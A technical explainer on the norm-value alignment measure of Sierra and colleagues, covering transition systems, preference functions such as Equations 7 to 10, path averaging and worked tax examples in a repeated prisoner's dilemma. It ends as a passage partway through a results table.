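# Measuring how far a norm promotes a value by averaging preference changes along the paths it permits

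## States, norms and values as the measure defines them

The degree of alignment of a norm with a value is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far the norm (a rule) promotes the value (something people care about). For example, the norm might be an income tax and the value equality. A positive number means that a society under the tax moves, on average, towards states that rank higher for equality, and a negative number means that it moves towards states that rank lower. Zero means that equality doesn't change, or that its rises and falls cancel out.

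Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman, Pablo Noriega, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perello-Moragues, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) near Barcelona, proposed the measure in 2019. Their talk was first on the schedule of RAIA (2019), a workshop on responsible artificial intelligence agents, on 14 May at Concordia University in Montreal. The workshop was part of AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. The written paper, *Value alignment* by Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October 2021.

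The 2019 measure addresses the value alignment problem, which is how to make sure that autonomous software, and the systems in which it acts, behave in accordance with human values. Norms matter to this problem because they govern behaviour, but a norm made for the sake of a value can fail to serve it. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe norms as constraints that set the limits of acceptable conduct, and values as objectives that agents pursue within those limits. The limits may exclude conduct of high value, and the norms may not promote what the regulation was for. Sileno and Zurek treat checking the norms as a separate task that regulators have to keep doing, and the 2019 measure is a way to do it with numbers.

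### Worlds, paths and norms

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a labelled transition system, a standard construction in theoretical computer science. The system, written (S, A, T), has three parts: the states that the world can be in (S), the actions that can change it (A), and the transitions between states (T). Each transition is a triple (s, a, s′), meaning that action a can take the world from state s to state s′.

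A state describes the world at one moment, as completely as the modeller's purposes require. In the 2019 example, a repeated two-player game, a state is a pair of numbers giving each player's winnings so far. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) adapted the measure to design tax rules for a simulated society. Their state lists the wealth and wealth bracket of each of 200 agents, and they define an action as a joint action, which is everything that all the agents do at one step. Anything left out of the state has no influence on the result, so a modeller can bias the result by choosing which variables to include.

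A path is a sequence of transitions in which each starts where the previous one ended. A path of ten transitions therefore passes through eleven states. Under the 2019 definition, a path can begin in any state, while Montes and Sierra require every path to begin in the same initial state.

Sierra and colleagues define a norm as a logical formula that sets the conditions under which an agent can or cannot perform an action, and what holds afterwards. A norm can therefore rule out an action, or allow it but change the resulting state. Their example is a tax on salaries. Without taxes, the action "salary received" takes a person from a state with Money = x to a state with Money = x + salary. With a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state with Money = x + 0.8 × salary. Someone who starts with €500 and earns €1,000 a month has €1,500, €2,500 and €3,500 after the first, second and third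 paydays without the tax, and €1,300, €2,100 and €2,900 with it.

Applying a set of norms N to the transitions of a world in this way produces a "normative world", (S_N, A, N, T_N). The measure uses only the paths of this normative world, so a number for the 20% tax describes how things go under the tax. To learn what the tax itself contributes, one has to compute the same number for the untaxed world, or for another tax, and compare the two.

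A norm system is a set of norms in force together, with all their rates and fines fixed. The rate is part of the norm, so a 20% tax and a 30% tax make two different norm systems. Montes and Sierra add that regulating a transition generally takes several norms. In their tax society, agents' wealth at the next step depends both on the rates they pay into a common fund and on another norm that determines how the fund is redistributed.

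*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) and the 2022 paper change the definition slightly. They define the transitions of the normative world as a subset of the original ones, so norms can only remove possibilities. The salary example does not fit this definition, because the untaxed world has no transition in which payday brings in 80% of the salary. It can fit if the original world is richer. In the 2022 society, agents without regulation can exchange money as they see fit, so a tax rule can count as a selection among exchanges that were already possible. The fit is still imperfect, because the common fund earns 5% at every step, which exchange alone would not produce. Both definitions give the same alignment if the permitted paths are the same, but the later one requires the modeller to foresee, when describing the unregulated world, every state that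 a norm could bring about.

From any starting point, the salary world has only one path of a given length, because nobody in it makes choices. When agents do have choices, there can be many paths. Two players with two moves each have four joint actions per round, which makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different paths over ten rounds. The measure averages scores over such paths. If some paths are likelier than others, the natural average is the expected value, which is the sum of each path's score times its probability. If there are too many paths to go through, the average can be estimated by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing a few thousand paths at random and averaging their scores. The estimate tends to get closer to the true average as more paths are drawn.

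### The four assumptions

The measure follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as standards that agents hold. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs strongly linked to feeling that refer to desirable goals, serve as standards, and transcend specific actions and situations. Norms, by contrast, usually concern something specific. Because values are so broad, someone has to specify what a value means in each case. In an example from Montes and Sierra, equality in tax policy can mean redistributing wealth, while at home it can mean splitting the chores evenly. In their approach, the system's designer specifies the meaning. The 2019 paper attaches each value to a particular agent, so an alignment score always depends on someone's view of the value, and two people who both prize equality may score the same tax differently.

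The measure also assumes that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. The arithmetic depends on this consequentialist assumption, which makes it possible to compare two states of the world and judge an action by whether the state after it is better than the state before. A footnote accepts that the assumption also requires commensurable values, ones that people can weigh on a common scale, though it doesn't require any particular way of combining them. Sileno and Zurek observe that values may attach to procedures themselves, but the measure can count such values only indirectly, through what the state records. Fair treatment by officials can still count if the state records how officials treat people. If it records only wealth, a tax that officials assess arbitrarily will score the same as one they assess with care whenever the money ends up in the same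 hands.

Sierra and colleagues treat norms as a social means of promoting desired behaviour and discouraging undesired behaviour through incentives that change the outcomes of actions. Montes and Sierra consider only prescriptions, the rules that a central authority or a designer imposes. They set aside conventions, which spread through a population without anyone imposing them. Agents may be unable to break a prescription, as when software does not offer the forbidden action, or they may be free to break it but risk a penalty. The model allows both kinds. In the tax society, the parameters of the norms include the tax rates, the fine for evasion and the probability of catching an evader.

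The remaining assumption is that the setting is a regulated online system. At any moment such a system is in one explicit state, the same for all agents, and only events that the system admits and actions that comply with its rules can change that state. Sierra and colleagues take these postulates from a paper by Noriega and others. In *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues describe participants who may be people or programs, who come and go, and who are not necessarily competent or benevolent. Only what passes through the system's own technology can have an effect inside it. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza name Uber, Airbnb and the management of ambulatory services in a large hospital as systems of this general type.

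The operator of a platform like that can log every variable in the state. Nobody can do this for a national economy, where people also pay each other in cash. The salary tax therefore illustrates the definitions but is some way from their intended use, and Montes and Sierra say that their own tax society does not reliably reflect actual tax policy.

### Why the number belongs to the norm

Much research focuses on the agents' own values, building them into the reasoning by which an agent selects its plans or decides whether to obey a rule. Montes and Sierra grant that such methods are transparent and easy to explain. But the methods need a lot of explicitly encoded information and complete access to the agent's inner architecture, and the host of a platform often did not build the agents that use it. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) make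 this point about shared social spaces in general, where the participants' intentions are not public knowledge. The manifesto had already defined the agents in such systems as "opaque", meaning that the system in principle has no access to their decision models or internal states.

The host controls the rules. Because alignment is assigned to the norm, it measures the part of the system that someone can redesign. In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra count the model's separation from the agents' decision-making and goals as an advantage, because it lets the model apply to any kind of agent.

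This holds for the definition but only partly for the calculation. Norms fix what each action leads to, and agents choose among the actions still open to them, so the next state depends on both. Calculating the number therefore requires an assumption about what the agents will do. Sierra and colleagues assume that all transitions are equally likely, though they say that in reality they are not. A host who cannot inspect the agents can still use the platform's records to correct a bad assumption about their behaviour, which is much easier than correcting a mistaken belief about their inner values.

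The measure also differs from earlier work on choosing norms to promote values. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) starts from ratings, declared by the designer, of how far each candidate norm supports each value on a scale from −1 to 1. In its example of airport border control, a norm that simply lets all passengers cross has a rating of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. An optimisation program then uses the ratings to pick the best set of norms. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar later acknowledged in *Value-aligned AI* that such ratings are difficult to find and can bias the selection.

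Sierra and colleagues calculate this rating instead of taking it as an input. For the airport, one would have to model passengers crossing the border under the norm and work out how safety changes along the way. A critic can then dispute individual steps of the model, whereas a bare rating of −1 comes with no steps to examine. Somebody still has to judge how much better or worse one state of the airport is than another as regards safety. In the 2019 measure, the preference function expresses that judgement by giving every change of state a number from −1 to 1.

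## Scoring a single change of state

Sierra and colleagues write the preference function as Prf: S × S × G × V → [−1, 1]. It takes two states from S, an agent from the set G and a value from the set V. For a fixed agent α and value v, Prf(s, s′) is how much α prefers state s′ to state s in view of v. A positive number means α prefers s′, a negative number means α prefers s, and zero means α ranks them equally. The further the number is from zero, the stronger the preference.

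*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) restates the 2019 model but reverses its sign convention, so a positive number means that the first state is better. Combining a scoring function from one source with the averaging formula from the other gives every alignment the wrong sign.

### What the score may depend on

States differ in the properties that hold in them, so Sierra and colleagues require a preference to depend on the properties relevant to the value, a set they call Φ. For equality between men and women, Φ might contain equal salaries and equal parental leave. It would not contain the property that engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Their Equation 5 puts the requirement as follows:

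Prf(s, s′) = f(P(s ⊨ Φ), P(s′ ⊨ Φ))

Here P(s ⊨ Φ) is the degree to which state s satisfies the properties in Φ. Sierra and colleagues call it a probability, though it need not involve chance. They leave both P and f to future work.

Equation 5 leaves f unspecified, so it allows almost any pattern of scores between states that differ in P. It doesn't even require a score of zero for a step that leaves P unchanged. However, two states that satisfy Φ to the same degree must get the same scores in every comparison, so a change in engineers' pay alone cannot affect the result.

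### Four functions for equality

The 2019 paper gives concrete functions only in its example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between players α and β. If both cooperate, each wins 6. If both defect, each wins 3. If only one defects, the defector wins 9 and the other player nothing. In a state (x, y), x is α's total and y is β's, and neither total can ever fall. Sierra and colleagues offer four functions for equality, all from α's point of view and each with a description in words:

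- **Equation 7:** Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′). Player α prefers states with more equal winnings.
- **Equation 8:** Prf(s, s′) = (1 − |y′ − x′| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / max(x′, x). Player α prefers more equal states, but only if α's own gain is not lower.
- **Equation 9:** Prf(s, s′) = ½ × ((x′ − x) / max(x, x′) − (y′ − y) / max(y, y′)). Player α prefers states with a higher gain for α, but only if equality is not lower.
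- **Equation 10:** Prf(s, s′) = (x′ − x) / max(x′, x). Player α prefers states with a higher gain for α, whatever happens to equality.

The table applies all four to the same six changes, each of which can occur in one round of the game.

| Round | Change of state | Eq. 7 | Eq. 8 | Eq. 9 | Eq. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (6, 6) → (12, 12) | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Both defect | (6, 6) → (9, 9) | 0 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
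| Only α defects | (6, 6) → (15, 6) | −0.60 | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| Only β defects | (6, 6) → (6, 15) | −0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Only β defects | (15, 6) → (15, 15) | +0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | (15, 6) → (21, 12) | +0.17 | +0.16 | −0.11 | +0.29 |

Equation 7 matches its description. The score is the gap between the two players' winnings before the change minus the gap after it, with each gap divided by the richer player's total at that point. When winnings go from (6, 6) to (15, 6), the relative gap grows from 0 to 9/15, so the score is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. A round of mutual cooperation that takes the players from (0, 9) to (6, 15) leaves them 9 apart, but the relative gap falls from 1 to 0.60, so the score is 1 − 0.60 = +0.40.

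Equation 7 is undefined at (0, 0), the natural starting point of the game, because its first fraction is 0/0. One convention treats two players with nothing as perfectly equal and sets the fraction to zero. Another leaves out the first round. Suppose α cooperates and β defects ten times in a row. Under the first convention, the first round scores −1 and the other nine score zero, because β holds everything before and after each of them, so the average is −0.1. Under the second, the average is zero. Sierra and colleagues do not state which convention they used. Equations 8 to 10 also give 0/0, but only when a player has nothing both before and after the round, and zero is then the obvious value.

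Equation 8 does not match its description. It multiplies α's relative gain by the equality of the new state and ignores how equal the old state was. The step from (6, 6) to (15, 6) therefore scores 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.24, even though it destroys perfect equality. The step from (15, 6) to (15, 15) scores zero, even though it fits the description by restoring perfect equality at no cost to α. When α loses money, the formula perversely gives a worse score to the same loss if the new state is more equal. Going from (10, 5) to (5, 5) scores −0.50, while going from (10, 5) to (5, 10) scores −0.25.

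The mismatch is greater still in Equation 9. According to its description, α's gain counts only if equality does not fall, but when α wins 9 and β wins nothing, starting from (6, 6), the score is +0.30. The same result in the opening round takes the players from equality to complete inequality, yet it scores +0.50, the highest score the function can reach in this game. The step from (15, 6) to (21, 12) makes α richer and the players more equal, but its score is negative. As long as no one loses money, Equation 9 simplifies to ½(y/y′ − x/x′), which is positive exactly when α's winnings rise as a proportion of β's. The function therefore favours equality while α is behind and inequality once α is ahead, so "relative advantage" would be a better name for the value.

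Equation 10 fits its own description, but it is hard to see why it should count as a reading of equality, since it does not include β's winnings. It gives α a score of 1 for going from nothing to any sum, whether 3 or 9, but only 0.09 for later winning 6 on top of 60. Under Equation 7, a score of 1 requires a move from complete inequality to complete equality, so the same score represents quite different changes under different functions.

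Equations 8 and 10 never give a negative result in this game, because x′ is never less than x. No norm can therefore be scored as misaligned with the value, however unequal it makes the players, and every norm that leaves α some winnings has a positive alignment. A designer can learn something from these scores only by comparing norms.

### Reversing a step and splitting it

The definition of Prf does not require two properties that a reader might take for granted. Antisymmetry means that the reverse step has the opposite score:

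Prf(s′, s) = −Prf(s, s′)

Additivity means that two steps in a row have the same total as the direct step:

Prf(s, s′) + Prf(s′, s″) = Prf(s, s″)

Without antisymmetry, Prf could be 0.5 in both directions, and α would prefer each of two states to the other. Equations 7, 9 and 10 are antisymmetric, but Equation 8 is not, because it uses the equality of the state after the change. Going from (5, 10) to (10, 10) scores +0.50 and going back scores −0.25, so a world that alternated between these two states would gain 0.25 each time it completed the cycle. The reverse step cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma as it stands, but a fine or a tax on wealth could cause it.

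Additivity is the stronger requirement. Setting all three states equal gives Prf(s, s) = 0, and setting s″ = s then gives antisymmetry. Additivity also fixes the form of the function. Prf is additive exactly when there is a state score g, a number for each single state, such that

Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s)

If Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s) for every pair of states, then Prf is additive, because (g(s′) − g(s)) + (g(s″) − g(s′)) = g(s″) − g(s). Conversely, suppose Prf is additive. Let s₀ be any reference state and define g(s) as Prf(s₀, s). Then Prf(s₀, s) + Prf(s, s′) = Prf(s₀, s′), so Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s). A different reference state adds the same constant to every score, which cancels in the difference.

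The condition is called Sincov's equation, after the mathematician Dmitrii Sincov, who solved it in 1903. Gronau (2014), in *Translation Equation and Sincov's Equation*, points out that the logician Gottlob Frege had already given the general solution in 1874, in a thesis that mathematicians ignored.

Equation 7 passes the test. Its state score is min(x, y) / max(x, y), the poorer player's winnings as a share of the richer player's. Equations 8, 9 and 10 fail. For example, if α's wealth goes from 10 to 30 in one step, Equation 10 gives 20/30 = 0.67. If it stops at 20 on the way, Equation 10 gives 10/20 + 10/30 = 0.83, and if it rises in twenty steps of 1, the total is 1.07.

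This matters even in a game where nobody loses money. Suppose player α has 6 and reaches 15 over three rounds. Three wins of 3 score 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.78, while one win of 9 followed by two rounds with no gain scores 0.60. Equation 10 therefore gives higher scores to norms that spread gains out, although this is not part of its description.

### A cycle with a positive score

When wealth can fall as well as rise, Equation 10 has a worse problem. Suppose that a norm lets α gain 10 in each of two steps and then takes 20 away, so that α's wealth goes 10, 20, 30, 10 and so on without end. The scores are:

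- 10 → 20: +10/20 = +0.50
- 20 → 30: +10/30 = +0.33
- 30 → 10: −20/30 = −0.67

The total is +0.17 per round of the cycle, or about 0.06 per transition, even though α ends each round exactly as rich as it began. If everyone's wealth follows the same course, the norm makes nobody richer but still has a positive alignment with personal gain for as long as it runs.

The surplus arises because Equation 10 divides each change by the larger of the two amounts. The 10 that α gains between 10 and 20 counts as a half, but when α loses it again in the fall from 30, it counts as only a third. The reverse path, 10, 30, 20, 10, scores 0.67 − 0.33 − 0.50 = −0.17. A path that returns to its starting amount therefore scores above zero if it rises slowly and falls suddenly, and below zero if it does the reverse. Equation 9 gives half the same surplus whenever β's wealth stays constant.

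Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, study this kind of leftover in pairwise comparisons, such as viewers' preferences between films. They expect the rises and falls in consistent scores to cancel around any loop. For three states i, j and k, they call the sum around the loop the "curl". The curl of Equation 10 on the states 10, 20 and 30 is the +0.17 above. They compare it with currency exchange. If a trader can change euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros at a profit, no single set of prices can account for the exchange rates. Similarly, no state score can account for a preference function with a leftover on some loop.

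If a function scores every pair of states in a finite set, as Prf does by definition, checking every set of three states is enough to test it for consistency. This check is not enough when a designer has scored only the transitions that occur. Jiang and colleagues give an example with missing pairs in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six is not.

### Circular preferences

Economists have used two-place scores for decades, mainly to describe people with nontransitive preferences, who may prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c. They call antisymmetry skew-symmetry. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), Shafer proved in 1974 that a skew-symmetric function can represent any continuous preference that ranks every pair of options. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) explains that such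 a function r allows cyclic preferences because the signs of r(x, y) and r(y, z) do not determine the sign of r(x, z).

In 1982, Fishburn extended the idea to gambles, using functions φ(p, q) that compare two lotteries p and q. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that when the lotteries' outcomes are independent, his theory coincides with regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what the other choice would have given them. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) describes ordinary expected utility as the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), which *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) calls separable. This case has the same form as the difference of state scores that additivity requires.

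This literature supports using a function that is not additive, but for a different purpose. In Fishburn's theory, the sign of φ(p, q) shows which of two gambles a person prefers. The alignment measure adds scores along a path, so the sizes of the scores must also be consistent with one another. In Equation 10, the signs are transitive, because α always prefers more money to less, and they correctly describe which state α would choose. But the sizes are inconsistent, which is enough to give the cycle a positive score.

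Preferences can also be genuinely circular. Jiang and colleagues point out that even one person may have circular preferences when judging by several criteria, and a value like equality between men and women has several. Suppose we compare three states, A, B and C, on equal pay, equal leave and equal promotion. Pay is most equal in C, then B, then A; leave is most equal in A, then C, then B; and promotion is most equal in B, then A, then C. Moving from A to B improves pay and promotion, moving from B to C improves pay and leave, and moving from C back to A improves leave and promotion. If a step's score is the number of properties that improve minus the number that get worse, divided by three, every step scores +0.33. The whole loop then scores +1, although it ends where it began.

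People may care how gains arrive and prefer steady growth to one windfall, and a defender of Equation 10 could appeal to this. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance of the scores could matter to someone who prefers a steady increase, but they propose it as a change to the averaging, where it is visible and open to debate. Equation 10 also gives a positive score to a cycle with a crash in every round, even though that cycle is not steady growth. If the history of α's wealth matters to the value, a modeller can include that history in the state and score it explicitly.

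### Starting from one score per state

The remedy is to choose a state score g with values between 0 and 1 and define Prf(s, s′) as g(s′) − g(s). This function lies between −1 and 1, is antisymmetric and additive, and gives every cycle a score of zero. It also fits Equation 5, with P as the state score and f as subtraction. Along a path the intermediate scores cancel, so only the first and last states count, which strongly affects the choice between counting changes and counting levels.

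*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, giving each path a single number for each value. In its road-trip example, that number is the sum of the road segments' scores, so preferences between whole trips cannot be circular. A loop can still have a positive total, because the scores are assigned to segments and need not cancel when the driver returns to the start.

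For personal gain, no function can provide the remedy and keep all the attractions of Equation 10. Equation 10 depends only on the ratio of new wealth to old, so it gives the same score in euros and in cents, and it always stays between −1 and 1. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, list its formula eighth among ten measures of relative change. They prove that the only additive measures of this kind are positive multiples of the logarithm, c × ln(x′/x). These have no upper limit, so they can leave the permitted range. With c = 0.1, a doubling of wealth scores 0.07, but a single step equal to fifteen doublings scores 1.04. The logarithm is also undefined when wealth is zero, as it is for both players at the start.

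The modeller has to give something up. If wealth always stays between a known minimum m, which is above zero, and a known maximum M, the modeller can use g(x) = ln(x/m) / ln(M/m). For wealth between 10 and 30, the three steps of the cycle then score +0.63, +0.37 and −1, which add up to zero. If zero wealth has to be possible, the modeller can use the simpler g(x) = x/M, but this drops the idea that the same gain means more to a poor player. In ten untaxed rounds of the prisoner's dilemma nobody can win more than 90, so with M = 90 a win of 9 scores 0.1 whether α is rich or poor. With either function, the size of every score depends on a ceiling chosen beforehand, which must be the same for all the norms being compared.

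The remedy also excludes some attitudes that are easy to understand, including the one that Equation 8 is supposed to express. Take the states A = (10, 20), B = (10, 12) and C = (9, 9), and suppose that α prefers a more equal state only if it does not make α poorer, and is otherwise indifferent. Then α prefers B to A, because B is more equal and α is no poorer there. State C is more equal than either, but α is poorer there, so α is indifferent between C and A and between C and B. A state score would have to give C the same number as both A and B, so A and B would have the same score, which contradicts α's preference for B. The nearest substitute is a weighted sum of equality and α's own wealth, but this drops the condition that α must not become poorer, because enough extra equality can make up for any given loss.

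Finally, someone has to supply the state scores. A hundred states need only 100 scores, against 4,950 comparisons between pairs, but Jiang and colleagues observe that most people would find it harder to rate twenty films than to compare them two at a time. Their method lets a designer start from comparisons. It uses least squares to find the state scores whose differences come closest to the stated preferences, and uses the remainder to measure how inconsistent those preferences were. Applied to the cycle of 10, 20 and 30, it subtracts a third of the surplus from each step, which leaves +0.44, +0.28 and −0.72. The state scores are then 0, 0.44 and 0.72. The correction in this example is small. For the three states with circular preferences about pay, leave and promotion, the method gives all three the same score, and the remainder is as large as the original preferences.

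## Averaging the scores into a degree of alignment

A preference function scores one transition, but a norm usually permits a great many. In their Definition 5, Sierra and colleagues combine the scores by averaging them:

Algn = Σ_p Σ_d Prf(p_I[d], p_F[d]) / Σ_p length(p)

Here p is a path, length(p) is the number of transitions in it, and d numbers those transitions from 1 to length(p). The d-th transition goes from the initial state p_I[d] to the final state p_F[d]. Σ_p sums over all the paths, and Σ_d sums over all the transitions in a path. The formula adds up the scores for the change from initial to final state in every transition of every path, then divides by the total number of transitions in all the paths.

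In the full notation, Algn is also labelled with the norm n, the value v, the agent α whose preferences supply the scores, and the original world (S, A, T), though the paths come from the normative world, where n applies.

Sierra and colleagues speak of "accumulated preferences", but the division turns the total into an average per step, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. If the preference function is a difference of state scores and every path has ten steps, an alignment of 0.05 means that the state score rises by 0.5 on average from the start of a path to its end.

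Taking the phrase "all paths" literally causes problems. A path can begin in any state and stop in any later one, so a world that runs through four states in a row contains three paths of one step, two of two steps and one of three steps. The middle transition lies on four of these six paths and each outer transition on three, so the middle one has 40% of the weight and the others 30% each, although Sierra and colleagues intend to weight all transitions equally. If a world contains a cycle, a path can go round it any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths and the fraction has no value. In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra require every path to be finite, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a world with a single cycle has finite paths of every length.

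### The sampled form and relative alignment

In practice, everyone uses a second formula. Sierra and colleagues give two reasons for it: scoring every possible transition is inefficient, and some worlds have infinitely many states. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of these, because the players' winnings can grow without limit. The second formula fixes the length of the paths at l transitions and draws x paths at random:

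Algn = Σ_p Σ_d Prf(p_I[d], p_F[d]) / (x × l)

The first sum now covers only the x paths in the sample, and d runs from 1 to l. Each path has l transitions, so the sample contains x × l of them. With 20,000 paths of ten rounds, the formula averages 200,000 scores.

Fixing the path length removes the problem with cycles, but the modeller has to choose the length l, and this choice can change the result. To run a simulation, the modeller also has to choose a starting state. Definition 5 does not need one because it covers paths from every state.

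Relative alignment compares two norms for the same value:

RAlgn(n1/n2) = Algn(n1) − Algn(n2)

The slash here means subtraction, not division. A positive result means n1 is better aligned than n2. Since each alignment lies between −1 and 1, the difference lies between −2 and 2. The comparison is fair only if both alignments use the same starting state, path length and assumptions about the agents' behaviour.

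### Averaging over steps or over paths

The formula in *Measuring Value Alignment* looks like a restatement of Definition 5, but it takes the average in two stages:

D = (1/|P|) Σ_p (1/|p|) Σ_d Prf(p_I[d], p_F[d])

Here |P| is the number of paths and |p| is the number of transitions in path p. The formula averages the scores within each path, then averages the results over the paths. The accompanying text describes an average "across all transitions in all paths", which is what Definition 5 computes.

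When the paths differ in length, the two rules can give very different results. Suppose a norm permits two paths, one with a single step that scores +1 and one with nine steps that score −0.1 each. Definition 5 pools the ten steps and gives (1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.01. The two-stage rule averages each path first and gives (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. If every step under another norm scores +0.1, that norm has an alignment of 0.1 by either rule. Pooling therefore ranks it above the first norm, while the two-stage rule ranks it below.

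This matters most when bad events cut paths short. In the example in *Measuring Value Alignment*, a self-driving car can be in one of three states: safe, unsafe or accident. Going from safe to unsafe scores −0.2 for safety, and going from unsafe to accident scores −0.4. Suppose one journey ends in an accident after these two steps, while another stays safe for a hundred steps that score zero. The pooled average is −0.6/102, or about −0.006. The path-by-path average is (−0.3 + 0)/2 = −0.15. The accident barely affects the pooled average because the journey that ended in it contributes only two of the 102 steps.

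For a norm that always has the car drive fast when safe, *Measuring Value Alignment* reports an alignment of around −0.22 over four possible paths but does not list them. One set that gives a similar result is safe to safe, safe to unsafe, unsafe to accident, and safe to unsafe to accident. The two-stage rule gives −0.225 for this set, and pooling gives −0.24.

A regulator who wants to know how journeys turn out should count each journey once, while someone interested in conditions at a typical moment should count each step once. The two rules agree when all paths have the same length, as in the sampled form, but the modeller then has to decide what happens after an accident. If the car stays in the accident state for another 98 steps that score zero, both journeys have a hundred steps and both rules give −0.003, which makes the accident count for even less.

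### Three taxes in the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues test the measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three norms. Norm n0 imposes no tax. Under n1, which they call incremental taxing, a player pays nothing on a gain of 0 or 3, pays 3 on a gain of 6, and pays 5 on a gain of 9. Under n2, a player pays a third of every gain. The table shows what α and β keep from one round.

| Round | No tax (n0) | Incremental tax (n1) | One-third tax (n2) |
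|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Neither tax returns any money to the players. Under the incremental tax, someone who wins 6 before tax keeps no more than someone who wins 3, so mutual cooperation pays no better than mutual defection, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma in the usual sense.

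Suppose α always cooperates, β picks each action with equal probability, and they play ten rounds. Suppose also that α judges equality by Equation 7, which scores each round by how much the relative gap between the players falls. Both players start with nothing, which counts as perfect equality.

Equation 7 is a difference of state scores, so the intermediate states cancel and the total over ten rounds is minus the relative gap at the end. This gap depends only on how many times β defects. Call this number k. Without a tax, α ends with 6 × (10 − k), and β ends with 9k more than α, which comes to 60 + 3k. The final inequality is therefore

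9k / (60 + 3k) = 3k / (20 + k)

Under the one-third tax, the gap is 6k and β has 40 + 2k, so the final inequality is again 3k/(20 + k). Under the incremental tax, the gap is 4k and β has 30 + k, so the final inequality is 4k/(30 + k). If β defects five times, the final inequality is 0.60 with no tax or with the one-third tax, and 0.57 with the incremental tax.

Since α has no choices in this case, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths, and one can average over all of them without sampling. They contain 10,240 transitions. The scores add up to −604.5 under no tax and under the one-third tax, and to −577.9 under the incremental tax. Dividing by 10,240 gives the alignments:

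- No tax: −0.0590
- One-third tax: −0.0590
- Incremental tax: −0.0564

The relative alignment of the incremental tax with respect to no tax is about +0.0026 on a scale from −1 to 1. The advantage is small but consistent, since the incremental tax leaves less inequality for every k from 1 to 9 and the norms tie only if β never defects or always does. The tax reduces inequality because it takes 56% of a gain of 9 but only 50% of a gain of 6, so β profits less from exploiting α.

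All three numbers are negative because the game starts from perfect equality, so no norm can score above zero. Only the differences between the norms are informative here, even though Sierra and colleagues interpret a negative alignment as misalignment.

No tax and the one-third tax tie because the one-third tax multiplies both players' winnings by two thirds, and Equation 7 depends only on the ratio between them. A flat tax of 1% or 99% would have the same alignment. A tax of 100% would do better than any of these, because it would keep both players at (0, 0), where every round scores zero. Anyone who uses Equation 7 to choose a tax therefore needs a second value, such as prosperity, to rule out making everyone equally poor.

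### The published orderings

Sierra and colleagues computed the alignments of the three norms for several kinds of play, using 20,000 sampled paths of ten rounds each. They published only the order of the norms, not the alignment scores, and didn't say how close two scores must be to count as a tie. In the table below, ">" means "better aligned than" and "=" means a tie.

| Play | Eq. 7 | Eq. 8 | Eq. 9 | Eq. 10 |
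|---|---|---|---|---|
| α cooperates, β random | n1 > n0 = n2 | all tie | all tie | n0 > n2 > n1 |
| α defects, β random | n1 > n0 = n2 | all tie | all tie | n0 = n1 > n2 |
| α random, β cooperates | n1 > n0 = n2 | all tie | all tie | all tie |
| α random, β defects | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 | n0 = n1 > n2 |
| Both random | all tie | all tie | all tie | all tie |

The preprint has a garbled symbol in the entry for Equation 10 when α always defects. *Responsible Autonomy* (Sierra, 2020), a set of conference keynote slides, shows the same results with that entry legible, so the table follows the slides.

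From these orderings, Sierra and colleagues conclude that the incremental tax suits a strong supporter of equality (Equation 7) however the players behave. Moderate supporters (Equations 8 and 9) also favour it when β always defects and therefore earns more than α, but otherwise have no favourite.

The paper does not state the players' starting wealth. The obvious guess is (0, 0), which Montes and Sierra state when they use the same game in 2020. The next table assumes this start and gives the alignments calculated from the printed formulas, averaged exactly over all possible paths. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies to both no tax and the one-third tax, and the second applies to the incremental tax. A single number applies to all three norms.

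| Play | Eq. 7 | Eq. 8 | Eq. 9 | Eq. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α cooperates, β random | −0.0590 / −0.0564 | 0.1326 / 0.1366 | −0.0347 | 0.2236 |
| α defects, β random | −0.0730 / −0.0564 | 0.1112 / 0.1366 | 0.0347 | 0.2929 |
| α random, β cooperates | −0.0590 / −0.0564 | 0.1326 / 0.1366 | 0.0347 | 0.2929 |
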